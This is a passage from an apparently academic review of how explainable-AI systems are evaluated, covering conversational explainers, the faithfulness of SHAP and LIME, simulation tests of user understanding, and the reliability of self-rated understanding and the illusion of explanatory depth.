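Barbu and colleagues decided how many turns of each type to include, so these scores are not error rates for everyday use. Only 98 of the 343 turns were direct questions like the one about patient 42, and the models got between 69 and 93 of those right. The researchers did not test the more powerful models they used to write and screen the turns, so the scores also don't show the best that current technology can do. They chose Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for their user study mainly because its service was more stable and easier to integrate, although it had trouble with conflicting context.

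Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. Krjutškov and colleagues contrast their system's 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 94% is the best result among four language models on 100 questions about energy use, 80 of which another language model had drafted. TalkToModel was tested on questions about diabetes that people had reworded. Two of the four language models scored between 74% and 79% in the same function-calling system, close to TalkToModel's best result, so the choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the design. Nguyen and colleagues report 86% to 96% for their system, but they counted only whether it chose the right function, which is easier than also getting the arguments right.

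### When the language model writes the explanation

Suppose the doctor asks an ordinary chatbot why the classifier classified patient 42 as high risk. The chatbot could write a sensible paragraph about age and blood pressure without running any explanation method. The paragraph might be sound medicine and still be wrong about the classifier, which may have given blood pressure no weight for this patient. There would be no computed result to check the paragraph against, as there is when a language model misquotes a SHAP value.

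Other systems compute an explanation first and then let a language model write freely about it. The language-model version of He and colleagues' chat works this way, and *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a model that discusses a fixed explanation with people who aren't AI experts. The risk is that the language model misinterprets the explanation.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared answers written by a language model with template answers. They took 20 excerpts from real conversations about loan and diabetes predictions, each with its original template answer, and had an OpenAI model write an alternative answer. The prompt contained the prediction, the computed explanation and the earlier conversation, along with an instruction to add no other information. Nine experts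 and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every excerpt.

Experts and laypeople both found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates'. But for answers based on SHAP, the experts gave the templates 4.55 for factual correctness and the language model 2.35. For answers based on written background knowledge, the scores were almost equal, at 4.52 and 4.60. The language model apparently rephrased text well but interpreted a description of a chart poorly.

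Feustel and colleagues traced many of the SHAP errors to the direction of the bars. In their charts, positive bars pointed towards a good outcome, such as a low risk of diabetes. They explained this in the prompt, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention instead and reported that a feature had counted against a person when it had counted in their favour. Laypeople still preferred its SHAP answers to the templates.

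These average ratings are less reliable than they appear because experts agreed only weakly about factual correctness, there were only five SHAP excerpts, and the SHAP charts failed to load for some participants. The reversed bars are still an error that affects the meaning of the answer, and a layperson reading a fluent sentence has little reason to suspect it.

### Faithful to the method, faithful to the model

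Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between whether the answer accurately reports what the explanation method produced and whether the method accurately describes the classifier. Their figures of 93.6% and 91.5% concern only the accuracy of the answer. Barbu and colleagues' templates likewise ensure that the doctor sees what SHAP produced, but they don't make SHAP more accurate. A dashboard that displays the same SHAP values has the same limitation.

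Slack and colleagues tested whether explanation methods were faithful to the classifier. They randomly changed the values of the features that a method ranked in the top half by importance for a case, and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. They then did the same with the bottom half. If the ranking is right, changing the top half should move the prediction more.

SHAP passed this test on the diabetes and reoffending data but failed it on the German credit data, where changing the features it ranked in the top half moved the prediction by 2.094 on average, less than the 3.007 from changing the bottom half. LIME, a feature-attribution method that fits a simple linear model to predictions for similar cases, did much better on the credit data, at about 3.9 for the top half and 0.8 for the bottom. A conversational explainer could therefore find the right loan applicant, run SHAP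 without error and report every number correctly, but still direct the user to the features that affect the prediction less.

The SHAP values may still be correct as Shapley values despite this result, because SHAP measures from a baseline and this test measures from the applicant's current values. But an applicant told that credit history was the most important feature could easily conclude that improving it would help most, and the attribution may then have misled her.

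TalkToModel tries to reduce this problem by choosing the explanation method for each case. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, adds small random changes to the features each one ranks highest, and scores the method by how far the prediction moves:

score = Σₖ (1/N) Σₙ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ mₖ) |

Here f is the classifier, x is the case, εₙ is one of N = 10,000 sets of random changes, and mₖ limits the changes to the k highest-ranked features. The outer sum runs from the top feature up to half of the features. Categorical features can't take small numerical changes, so the system sometimes replaces their values with others from the data. The system answers with the highest-scoring method unless the user has asked for a particular one. When scores are nearly equal, it prefers the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

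On the German credit data, the chosen explanations moved the prediction by 4.011 for the top half of the features and 0.788 for the bottom half. The system scores well partly because it selects explanations with almost the same test that Slack and colleagues used to judge them. It also chooses a method for each case, so the answer for patient 42 may come from SHAP and the answer for patient 43 from LIME. The two methods define importance differently, so a doctor who compares the answers may mistake a change of method for a difference between the patients.

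## Tests of what users know about a model

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if people learn nothing from it, and few researchers test whether people learn anything. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Rong and colleagues cite a figure of about 20%, but only among projects that evaluated explanations in some way.

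Researchers who do test people use several different tasks. In each of them, people can score well without understanding the model.

### Predicting the output

In a simulation task, users predict what the model will output for a given case. A loan officer might read about an applicant with a poor credit history and an income of £60,000, and predict whether the model will approve the loan. Her answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the applicant. Her score is the share of cases she gets right.

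Mindlin and colleagues describe predicting a model's output as a test of functional understanding, which is enough to work with a system. They distinguish this from structural understanding, which is knowledge of how the system works inside. People can predict a model well with a rule that isn't the model's own, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants did with time series.

In the task Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, users predict a model's output from a case and an explanation of that case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that many explanations reveal the output. LIME explanations, for instance, come with a predicted probability. The students who compared the lengths of Rawshan and colleagues' coloured bars used the same kind of shortcut. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

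People can also score well on these tests by knowing the subject rather than the model. Hase and Bansal used a small neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the network but could always tell who earned that much would therefore predict its output correctly about 83% of the time. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases in which the model's right and wrong predictions of each class were equally common, so that knowing the truth was no better than guessing. As a result, the model was wrong in half the test cases, compared with about one in six in ordinary use, so the scores don't measure how well people would predict its output in practice.

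Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every question. An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues let people decline to predict, which favours explanations that are clear about a few cases and useless for the rest.

Luck can produce a high score on a short test. With two classes, someone who guesses on ten cases has about a one-in-six chance of getting seven or more right. On 30 cases, the chance of guessing the same proportion correctly (21 or more) is only about 2%. More classes make lucky guesses less likely, but all-or-nothing scoring then gives no credit for near misses. Cheng and colleagues' admissions model had four classes, so a person who was one class off on every applicant would score zero despite knowing a good deal about the model.

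### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, users see a case and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an edited version of the case. For example, they might predict whether the model would approve a rejected applicant if she earned £35,000. Such questions are closer to what an applicant wants to know than those in ordinary simulation.

The easiest way to score well without understanding the model is to repeat its original output, since most small edits to an input leave the prediction unchanged. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that half of them changed the prediction. Common sense also helps when the likely effect of an edit is obvious, as with a higher income on a loan application. If the explanation is a counterfactual, it may contain the same change that the user is being tested on.

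One of Hase and Bansal's questions shows how an explanation can fail this test. A model that classified film reviews as positive or negative predicted "positive" for a review that called a film "bittersweet". Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction will almost certainly stay the same, picked out only that word. The edited version used "teary" instead, so the condition no longer held and the explanation gave no indication of the new prediction, which was negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

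Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that users make the edits themselves and try to change the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits because that is easier on a large scale. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts and could see how the model's confidence changed. Editing tests whether people can act on what they know, but someone who sees the confidence after every attempt can also change the output by trial and error.

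### Allowing for what people already know

Balancing the cases stops people from scoring well by knowing the truth, but they may still have a good idea of how a model behaves before they see any explanation. Hase and Bansal measured this with a test beforehand. Their simulation task had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 cases with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
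2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave more than 2,100 answers in all. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the income model's output correctly 70.7% of the time and the film-review model's output 62.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to their accuracy, with both tests combined.

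| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that lead to the other class) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by test instead of by data set, prototypes had a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. Each grouping involved ten comparisons, and neither gain would remain significant after a standard correction for that number. With so few participants, the study could also have missed real benefits. The researchers found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they had rated highly.

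On the income data, people scored 71% in the first test and about 82% after seeing LIME explanations. Without the first test, the 82% would have looked like a success for the explanations. The design doesn't support Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement between the two rounds must come from the explanations, because participants also studied the same 16 cases twice and answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated the procedure without explanations. But most of the gains are so small that practice can't have added much.

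Mindlin and colleagues also start with a test of intuition. Participants predict which people have a high income, without seeing the model's predictions, and face the same cases again at the end of the study. The researchers criticise Cheng and colleagues for omitting this test, and argue that the improvements in the earlier study may therefore not come from the explanations. But Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group, which should have had much the same intuitions on average as the other groups. An initial test does provide a starting point for each person, which makes it easier to detect a small gain and to notice if the groups were unequal by chance.

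### Allowing for difficult cases

Some cases are harder to predict than others, and a raw score treats them alike. Mindlin and colleagues adjusted for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest version, the chance that a person gets a case right depends on one number for the person's ability and one for the case's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

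| | Easy case (difficulty −1) | Medium case (0) | Hard case (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Software estimates the difficulty of each case from everyone's answers, so researchers don't set it in advance. A case that few people got right gets a high difficulty. Suppose two people each get 60% of their cases right, but the first had only easy cases and the second only hard ones. Solving the formula for ability gives −0.6 for the first person and 1.4 for the second.

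The adjustment matters most when people answer different cases. If everyone answers the same cases, this version of the formula ranks participants in the same order as their raw scores, including ties, and changes only the distances between them. Mindlin and colleagues compared their two groups with a statistical test that uses only this order, so if both groups had the same cases, the adjustment couldn't have affected the result.

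The formula also doesn't account for guessing. Its predicted chance of a correct answer falls towards zero on very hard cases, but a person who picks at random between two classes is right half the time. More elaborate versions add a parameter for guessing, but they need more data.

### Quizzes, mistakes and better models

Comprehension questions, like those in Cheng and colleagues' quiz, test users' knowledge of the model directly. They can cover facts about the whole model that would take many simulated cases to reveal, such as whether a feature ever affects the output.

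The weakness of these quizzes is that researchers write the questions themselves. People may be able to answer some of them from common sense. A question can also favour one interface by using its vocabulary. When asked which feature has the highest SHAP value, people who have seen a chart with that term in its title have an advantage over people who got the same information in a sentence. Since each team writes its own quiz, a score of 60% in one study isn't comparable to a score of 60% in another.

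Another approach is to ask people to find the model's errors. They see a prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and decide whether the prediction is right. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions a related experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who asked people to predict the answers and failures of a model that answers questions about images.

Error-finding tests can measure users' expertise in the subject instead of their knowledge of the model. An experienced doctor can spot a wrong diagnosis from the patient's record without knowing anything about the model. A simple count of correct judgements can also mislead. In a study by He and colleagues, participants were given ten loan applications, and the AI was right about seven of them. In an error-finding test with those applications, someone who accepted every prediction would score 70% without finding a single mistake. Researchers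 can avoid this by separately reporting the share of wrong predictions that people catch and the share of right ones that they accept.

In another kind of test, people compare models and choose the best. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, who tested whether explanations help people identify the best-performing of several models. This is a realistic task for a developer with two candidate models. But each comparison yields only one answer, and with two models about half of the people who guess will be right, so a study needs many participants or many pairs of models. People may also prefer the model whose explanations sound more sensible, which is reasonable when the worse model relies on something absurd but fails when it uses plausible features. A correct choice also doesn't show that the person could predict what the chosen model will do.

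### Naming the important features

Rong and colleagues list another common test, in which people say which features are important in the model's predictions. A study by He and colleagues used a version of this test as its only objective measure of understanding. For each loan application, participants picked the three features that had most influenced their decision. The researchers compared these picks with the SHAP ranking of all 11 features for that applicant.

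They scored the match with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure developed for search results. The feature with the largest SHAP value, ignoring its sign, has a relevance of 11, the next has 10, and so on down to 1. Each pick's relevance is divided by log₂ 2 = 1 if the user ranked it first, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 if second, and log₂ 4 = 2 if third and last. The score is the sum of these results divided by the highest possible sum.

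Suppose a user picks the features that SHAP ranks 1st, 5th and 8th, in that order.

| Place in the user's list | SHAP rank of the pick | Relevance | Points earned | Best possible points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 11 | 11 / 1 = 11.00 | 11 / 1 = 11.00 |
| 2 | 5th | 7 | 7 / 1.585 = 4.42 | 10 / 1.585 = 6.31 |
| 3 | 8th | 4 | 4 / 2 = 2.00 | 9 / 2 = 4.50 |
| Total | | | 17.42 | 21.81 |

The score is 17.42 / 21.81, or about 0.80, which looks high for a list in which two of the three features are wrong. Random picks average about 0.59, since the mean relevance is 6, and even the worst possible list scores 0.17. Someone who names the top feature first and picks the other two at random averages 0.79. On a loan application, many people would put credit history first without having seen the model. If SHAP also ranks it first, they can score near 0.8 without knowing anything else about the model.

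The calculation above uses linear gain, which leaves each relevance value unchanged. Another common version replaces each relevance r with 2ʳ − 1, which gives the top features far more weight. The same three picks would then score 0.72, and random picks would average 0.27. The paper by He and colleagues gives the relevance values but not the gain used. Readers can find it in the code that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) released in *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*.

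A more serious problem is that participants were asked which features they based their own decisions on, not which ones mattered to the model. Suppose the loan officer knows that the model relies mainly on credit history, but thinks this is unfair to young applicants and bases her decision on income instead. She would get a low score even though she understands the model. A colleague could get a perfect score just by copying the top three bars from the SHAP chart.

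The study's data fit this concern. Participants with higher scores agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.469) and were less likely to keep a correct first decision when the AI then gave them wrong advice (a correlation of −0.297). One would expect these correlations if the measure partly reflects how far people have adopted the AI's reasons as their own. They don't prove that the measure is faulty, because people who understand a model may well trust it more.

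Using SHAP as the answer key has two drawbacks. The ranking ignores the direction of each effect, so a user can get full marks without knowing whether the applicant's credit history counted for or against her. The top-ranked features may also not be the ones that move the prediction most, as Slack and colleagues found on credit data. A user who had correctly worked out the most influential features from many what-if edits could therefore lose marks.

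### With the interface open or closed

The same test question measures different things depending on whether people can still use the interface, because those who can may look up the answer, while those who can't must rely on memory.

| Test | What people could see while answering |
|---|---|
| Barbu and colleagues: name the top feature for a patient | The chat or the dashboard |
| Nguyen and colleagues: questions about a diabetes classifier | The chat |
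| Cheng and colleagues: 12-question quiz | Apparently the interface |
| Hase and Bansal: counterfactual simulation | An explanation of the original case |
| Hase and Bansal: simulation | Only the new case |
| Mindlin and colleagues: final simulation test | Only the case |
| Röber and colleagues: guess the model's price for new houses | Only the new house |

When users can consult the interface during a test, the test mainly measures how well they can find information. This is useful for evaluating software that people will have in front of them at work. A loan officer who can look up the effect of a higher income in ten seconds doesn't need to memorise it. But the test can end up measuring which tools an interface contains, since a what-if tool directly answers some questions that a SHAP chart does not.

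A test taken with the interface closed measures what people have learned about the model. This matters when they have to predict what the model will do without help, for example when an officer advises a customer who hasn't applied yet. Rawshan and colleagues tested the same people with the interface open and with it closed, and got very different results.

A poor result on a closed test is harder to interpret, because people may have understood an explanation and then forgotten it. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* reduced this problem by alternating between training and test cases. Mindlin and colleagues also tested participants along the way, asking them after each explanation to predict the output for a modified version of the same case. The final test came later. Their study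 can therefore distinguish people who never understood an explanation from people who could apply it immediately but not later.

### Why good decisions don't show understanding

Many studies measure how well people make decisions with a model's help. Decisions can easily improve without any improvement in understanding, and vice versa, but some of these studies, such as Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, treat better decisions as a sign of better understanding.

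In He and colleagues' loan experiment, participants' final decisions were right 64.5% of the time on average, while the AI was right 70% of the time. A participant who ignored every explanation and copied the AI's advice would have beaten the average without learning anything about the model. Conversely, a loan officer who could predict every one of the model's outputs might still decide badly, because to improve on the model she has to know which outputs are wrong, and that depends on facts about the applicants.

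Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of test in their 2020 paper *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. In one, people used explanations to predict the AI's decision, which the researchers call a proxy task because it stands in for real use. In the other, people made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task.

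They cautioned researchers about using simulation to choose explanations for decision support. Equally, researchers who measure only decisions can't conclude that people have come to understand the model. Simulation is still the more direct test of understanding, because it checks people's answers against the model's behaviour.

In a 2026 meta-analysis of experiments in which people classified cases, Haag found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations were not the main cause. If most of the gain comes from the AI's advice itself, decision accuracy is a better measure of the model's quality than of what people have learned from its explanations.

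### When a language model explains itself

These tests also work for much larger models. A language model can explain its own answer, but the explanation may not match how the model reached it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test whether such explanations are useful even so.

Researchers showed 28 people general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, along with GPT-4's answer to each. The participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups, which the researchers had produced in different ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The table shows how often people predicted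 GPT-4's answer correctly.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes an underlying assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
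| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't improve people's predictions at all for two of the seven kinds of follow-up, though Hong and Roth write that the improvement was consistent. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

Accuracy depended far more on the choice of follow-up questions than on the explanations, ranging from 36% to 82% when people saw no explanation. On the easiest questions, people could assume that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, which left little for an explanation to add. On questions that changed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often didn't include the condition that had changed. People who gave the true answer would also have predicted GPT-4 correctly whenever it was right, because the follow-ups, unlike Hase and Bansal's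 balanced cases, weren't designed to separate its answers from the facts.

Participants' written reasons show how explanations helped or misled them. People did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up. In other cases, a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

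Hong and Roth also had two other language models take the test in place of people. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for the human participants. One language model's predictions matched people's answers to the same questions only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match them half the time. A researcher who had relied on the language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

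*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes a more modest use for artificial test-takers, which is to help choose which explanations to try on people. The researchers trained a program to do the same task as people, using the same explanations, and compared its results with human ones, including Hase and Bansal's and those of new participants who each predicted 15 cases without feedback. If a program can't learn to predict a model from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. People may still be unable to use an explanation that does contain the information, even when a program can.

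## Ratings of how well users feel they understand

Writing a good test of understanding takes work, so many researchers ask users to rate their own understanding instead. Of the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 22 collected such ratings and 25 tested understanding. Only nine did both, so few of the studies can show whether users understand a model as well as they think they do.

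### What the questionnaires ask

The simplest instrument is a single statement, such as "I understand how this model makes decisions", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment that did this. In each round, participants read a short text, a question and a virtual agent's explanation, rated their understanding and agreement, and chose one of four answers. Researchers can therefore compare each rating with a scored answer. But the score measures whether participants answered correctly, which they might do without understanding the agent. Participants also saw the correct answer and their running total after each question, so their later ratings may partly reflect how well they were doing.

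One careless click can distort a single rating. Longer questionnaires reduce this problem by averaging several answers, but the statements may not all measure the same thing. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) presents one such questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in which people rate seven statements on five levels of agreement. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system.

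| Statement (shortened) | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| From the explanation, I know how the tool works | Perceived understanding |
| The explanation is satisfying | Liking |
| It has sufficient detail | Opinion of the explanation's content |
| It seems complete | Opinion of the explanation's content |
| It tells me how to use the tool | Ease of use |
| It is useful to my goals | Usefulness |
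| It shows me how accurate the tool is | Grounds for trust |

Only the first statement is directly about whether people know how the system works. If strong agreement scores 5, someone who strongly disagrees with that statement and strongly agrees with the other six still averages 4.4. Rong and colleagues list the scale as a measure of usability, which fits most of its content better.

Users also have trouble judging whether an explanation is complete, because they can't see what it leaves out. The rejected applicant's SHAP chart might seem complete to her even though it doesn't show the 0.70 cut-off. *Measures for explainable AI* itself warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

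A third instrument, the Trust in Automation questionnaire, has a subscale for understanding and predictability. Its items cover, for example, whether people could understand why things happened and whether the system reacted unpredictably. He and colleagues used this subscale in their loan experiment and counted it as a measure of trust, because earlier research treats both as qualities a trustworthy system should have.

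Predictability differs from understanding. A model that rejects every application is perfectly predictable, even to someone who has no idea why it does so. A user who has worked out exactly when a model behaves erratically might still rate its predictability low.

He and colleagues used separate questions to measure perceived understanding and to ask whether the explanations were complete, coherent, clear and useful. People's general propensity to trust automated systems still had a significant effect on every dimension of understanding they rated. Trusting people may simply give higher ratings, or they may pay more attention to explanations and learn more. The effect of trust matters less when researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups than when they use ratings to identify which individuals understand the model.

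A low rating may also reflect confusion about the model's inputs rather than the explanation. A loan officer who doesn't know what "credit utilisation" means can't learn much from a chart that ranks it first. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a validated scale for how understandable the features in a table are. The scale could help researchers tell whether the inputs or the explanation confused people, but it doesn't measure what they know about the model.

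### Two meanings of "how it works"

Even a question plainly about understanding can mean different things. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "how does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suspected that people rate their understanding of a device highly partly because they are thinking about how to use it.

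In one experiment, 329 students rated their understanding of how 41 devices work, from staplers to cars. About half the students saw a picture of each whole device, and the others saw it opened up or taken apart. Everyone answered the same question on the same seven-point scale, but ratings averaged 5.37 with whole devices and 4.22 with visible parts. In a second experiment, without pictures, people who first answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms gave lower ratings than people who first answered questions about use.

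These were everyday devices, but the question is just as ambiguous for a dashboard. An officer who says she understands how the system works may mean that she knows which tab to open. The 1.15-point difference between the two groups of students is also larger than the 0.7-point difference between the highest and lowest average ratings in Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment. An interface that reveals more of a model's workings could therefore get lower ratings while teaching people more. Researchers who give a test before the questionnaire may also change the ratings just by the kind of questions they include.

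Wording the question more precisely helps. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment by Alter and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower when asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked how a ballpoint pen works. The lower ratings also changed less when people rated themselves again.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can misjudge their understanding even when they know which kind the question is about. The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe that one understands how something works better than one does. Rozenblit and Keil gave it this name in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the basic procedure:

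1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

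People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite a moderate effect of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This suggests that people are not just overconfident about everything, or more modest the second time they are asked.

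One proposed reason is that people know at once when they can't name a capital city, but have no clear idea what a full explanation of a zipper would contain. Another is that people who can name the main parts of something often assume they know how those parts work together.

A SHAP chart could easily encourage the second mistake, because it names the parts and puts a number on each. In the earlier loan example, the +0.175 for credit history did not show that the effect of credit history depended on income. A loan officer could remember that number, feel that she knows how the model treats credit history, and be wrong about the next applicant.

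### Testing for the illusion with SHAP

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test whether this happens. Their model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on the same public loan data that He and colleagues later used, and it estimated how likely a borrower was to default from seven features.

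Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate for each. Red or blue shading showed how far each detail had raised or lowered the estimate, according to its SHAP value. They could load other requests or enter an invented one. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and another 107 took part alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

The researchers defined three points on their seven-point scale. A 1 meant people could name the features and what the model predicted, a 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they understood the effect of individual values and how features might interact. People rated themselves after each stage.

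| Stage just completed | Average with a moderator | Average online |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after looking at a table of inputs and predictions for about five minutes. Their ratings rose significantly after they explored the SHAP values. But no group spent that second period without explanations, so extra time with the model may account for some of the rise.

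Six of the prediction questions asked which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, the model's estimate would fall into. The other two asked which of three borrowers the model would consider most or least risky. Guessing would get 1.86 of the eight right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something, but they still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

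Chromik and colleagues conclude that both groups had the illusion of explanatory depth, because 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a lower rating at the end than after exploring the explanations. The evidence is much stronger for the moderated group. As in Rozenblit and Keil's work, their ratings fell significantly when they tried to explain the model, before they were told how well they had done.

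Online, writing an explanation made no significant difference to the ratings, which dropped sharply only after people saw their results. They had clearly expected to do better. But people might react the same way to a poor score on a capital cities quiz, so the drop is weak evidence of an illusion specific to explanations. The steady ratings before the drop show that people don't lower their ratings simply because researchers keep asking.

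Effort may explain the difference between the groups. People with a moderator spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing their own, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes for people online. Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their understanding.

Psychological evidence for this account is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor gave some of their 255 students demanding memory tasks while the students first rated how well they understood historical events. The tasks had no direct effect on the illusion. In a later exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks tended to overestimate their understanding more.

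The low scores also contradict the first ratings less than they seem to. A person who chose 4 claimed only to know which features matter more than others, but placing a borrower's risk in the right 20-point range requires understanding closer to a 7. Someone could therefore choose 4, get a third of the questions right, and still have judged their understanding quite accurately. Asking people to rank the features would have tested a rating of 4 more fairly.

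He et al. suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance they observed in their loan experiment. They didn't ask participants to explain the model and then rate their understanding again, so this is only a hypothesis.

### Comparing a rating with a score

Most rating scales define their points less carefully than Chromik and colleagues did, which makes it even harder to compare ratings with test scores. If a loan officer rates her understanding at 5 out of 7 and then gets 48% of a simulation test right, it doesn't follow that she overestimated herself by 23 percentage points, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't mean she expected to get 71% right.

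But the rating and the test score are in different units. The scale starts at 1, so a 5 is two-thirds of the way up, but the user wasn't claiming that she would get 67% of the answers right. She may have meant that she understands the model well enough for her job, or better than her colleagues do. The 48% is just as hard to interpret alone, because it is no better than guessing between two equally likely answers but well above guessing among five.

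When people predict their own test score, their estimate is in the same units as their result. If the officer expects to get 7 of 10 questions right and gets 5, she has overestimated herself by two questions. She needs to know what the test is like, so researchers should show her a sample question and tell her how many answers a person would get right by guessing. They can ask again after the test, before she sees her result, to find out whether attempting the questions made her estimate more accurate.

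Another option is to ask users how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they gave with 80% confidence are right. Confidence ratings from 1 to 5 can't be checked this way. Participants in Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4 became much more confident when they saw explanations, while their accuracy barely changed. Without percentages, we can't tell whether they became overconfident or had been underconfident before.

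Self-ratings can also depend on whether people still have access to the interface when they give them. Zemla and Corral cite studies in which people believed they understood things better when they could look up information, for instance on the internet. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that being able to question an AI may have the same effect. A user with a conversational explainer open could mistake what it can tell her for what she already knows. Researchers could avoid this by closing the chat before asking for ratings.

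Researchers who have both predictions and scores can test whether people overestimate themselves on average, and whether those who expect to do better actually do. Suppose three officers predict scores of 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and get 6, 5 and 4. The correlation between prediction and score is perfect even though each officer overestimated by three points, so a high correlation doesn't rule out that people are overestimating their understanding.

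Splitting people by score can make weaker participants look worse at judging themselves than they are. Suppose everyone predicts a score of 6, and the actual scores range from 3 to 9 with an average of 6. The person who scored 3 overestimated by three points and the person who scored 9 underestimated by three, although both made the same prediction. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their abilities, to regression to the mean, a statistical pattern of this kind. How large a part is still debated.

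### How noise hides a relation

Studies that collect both ratings and test scores often report the correlation between them. A weak correlation may mean that people judge their own understanding poorly, but it can also arise because either measure is noisy.

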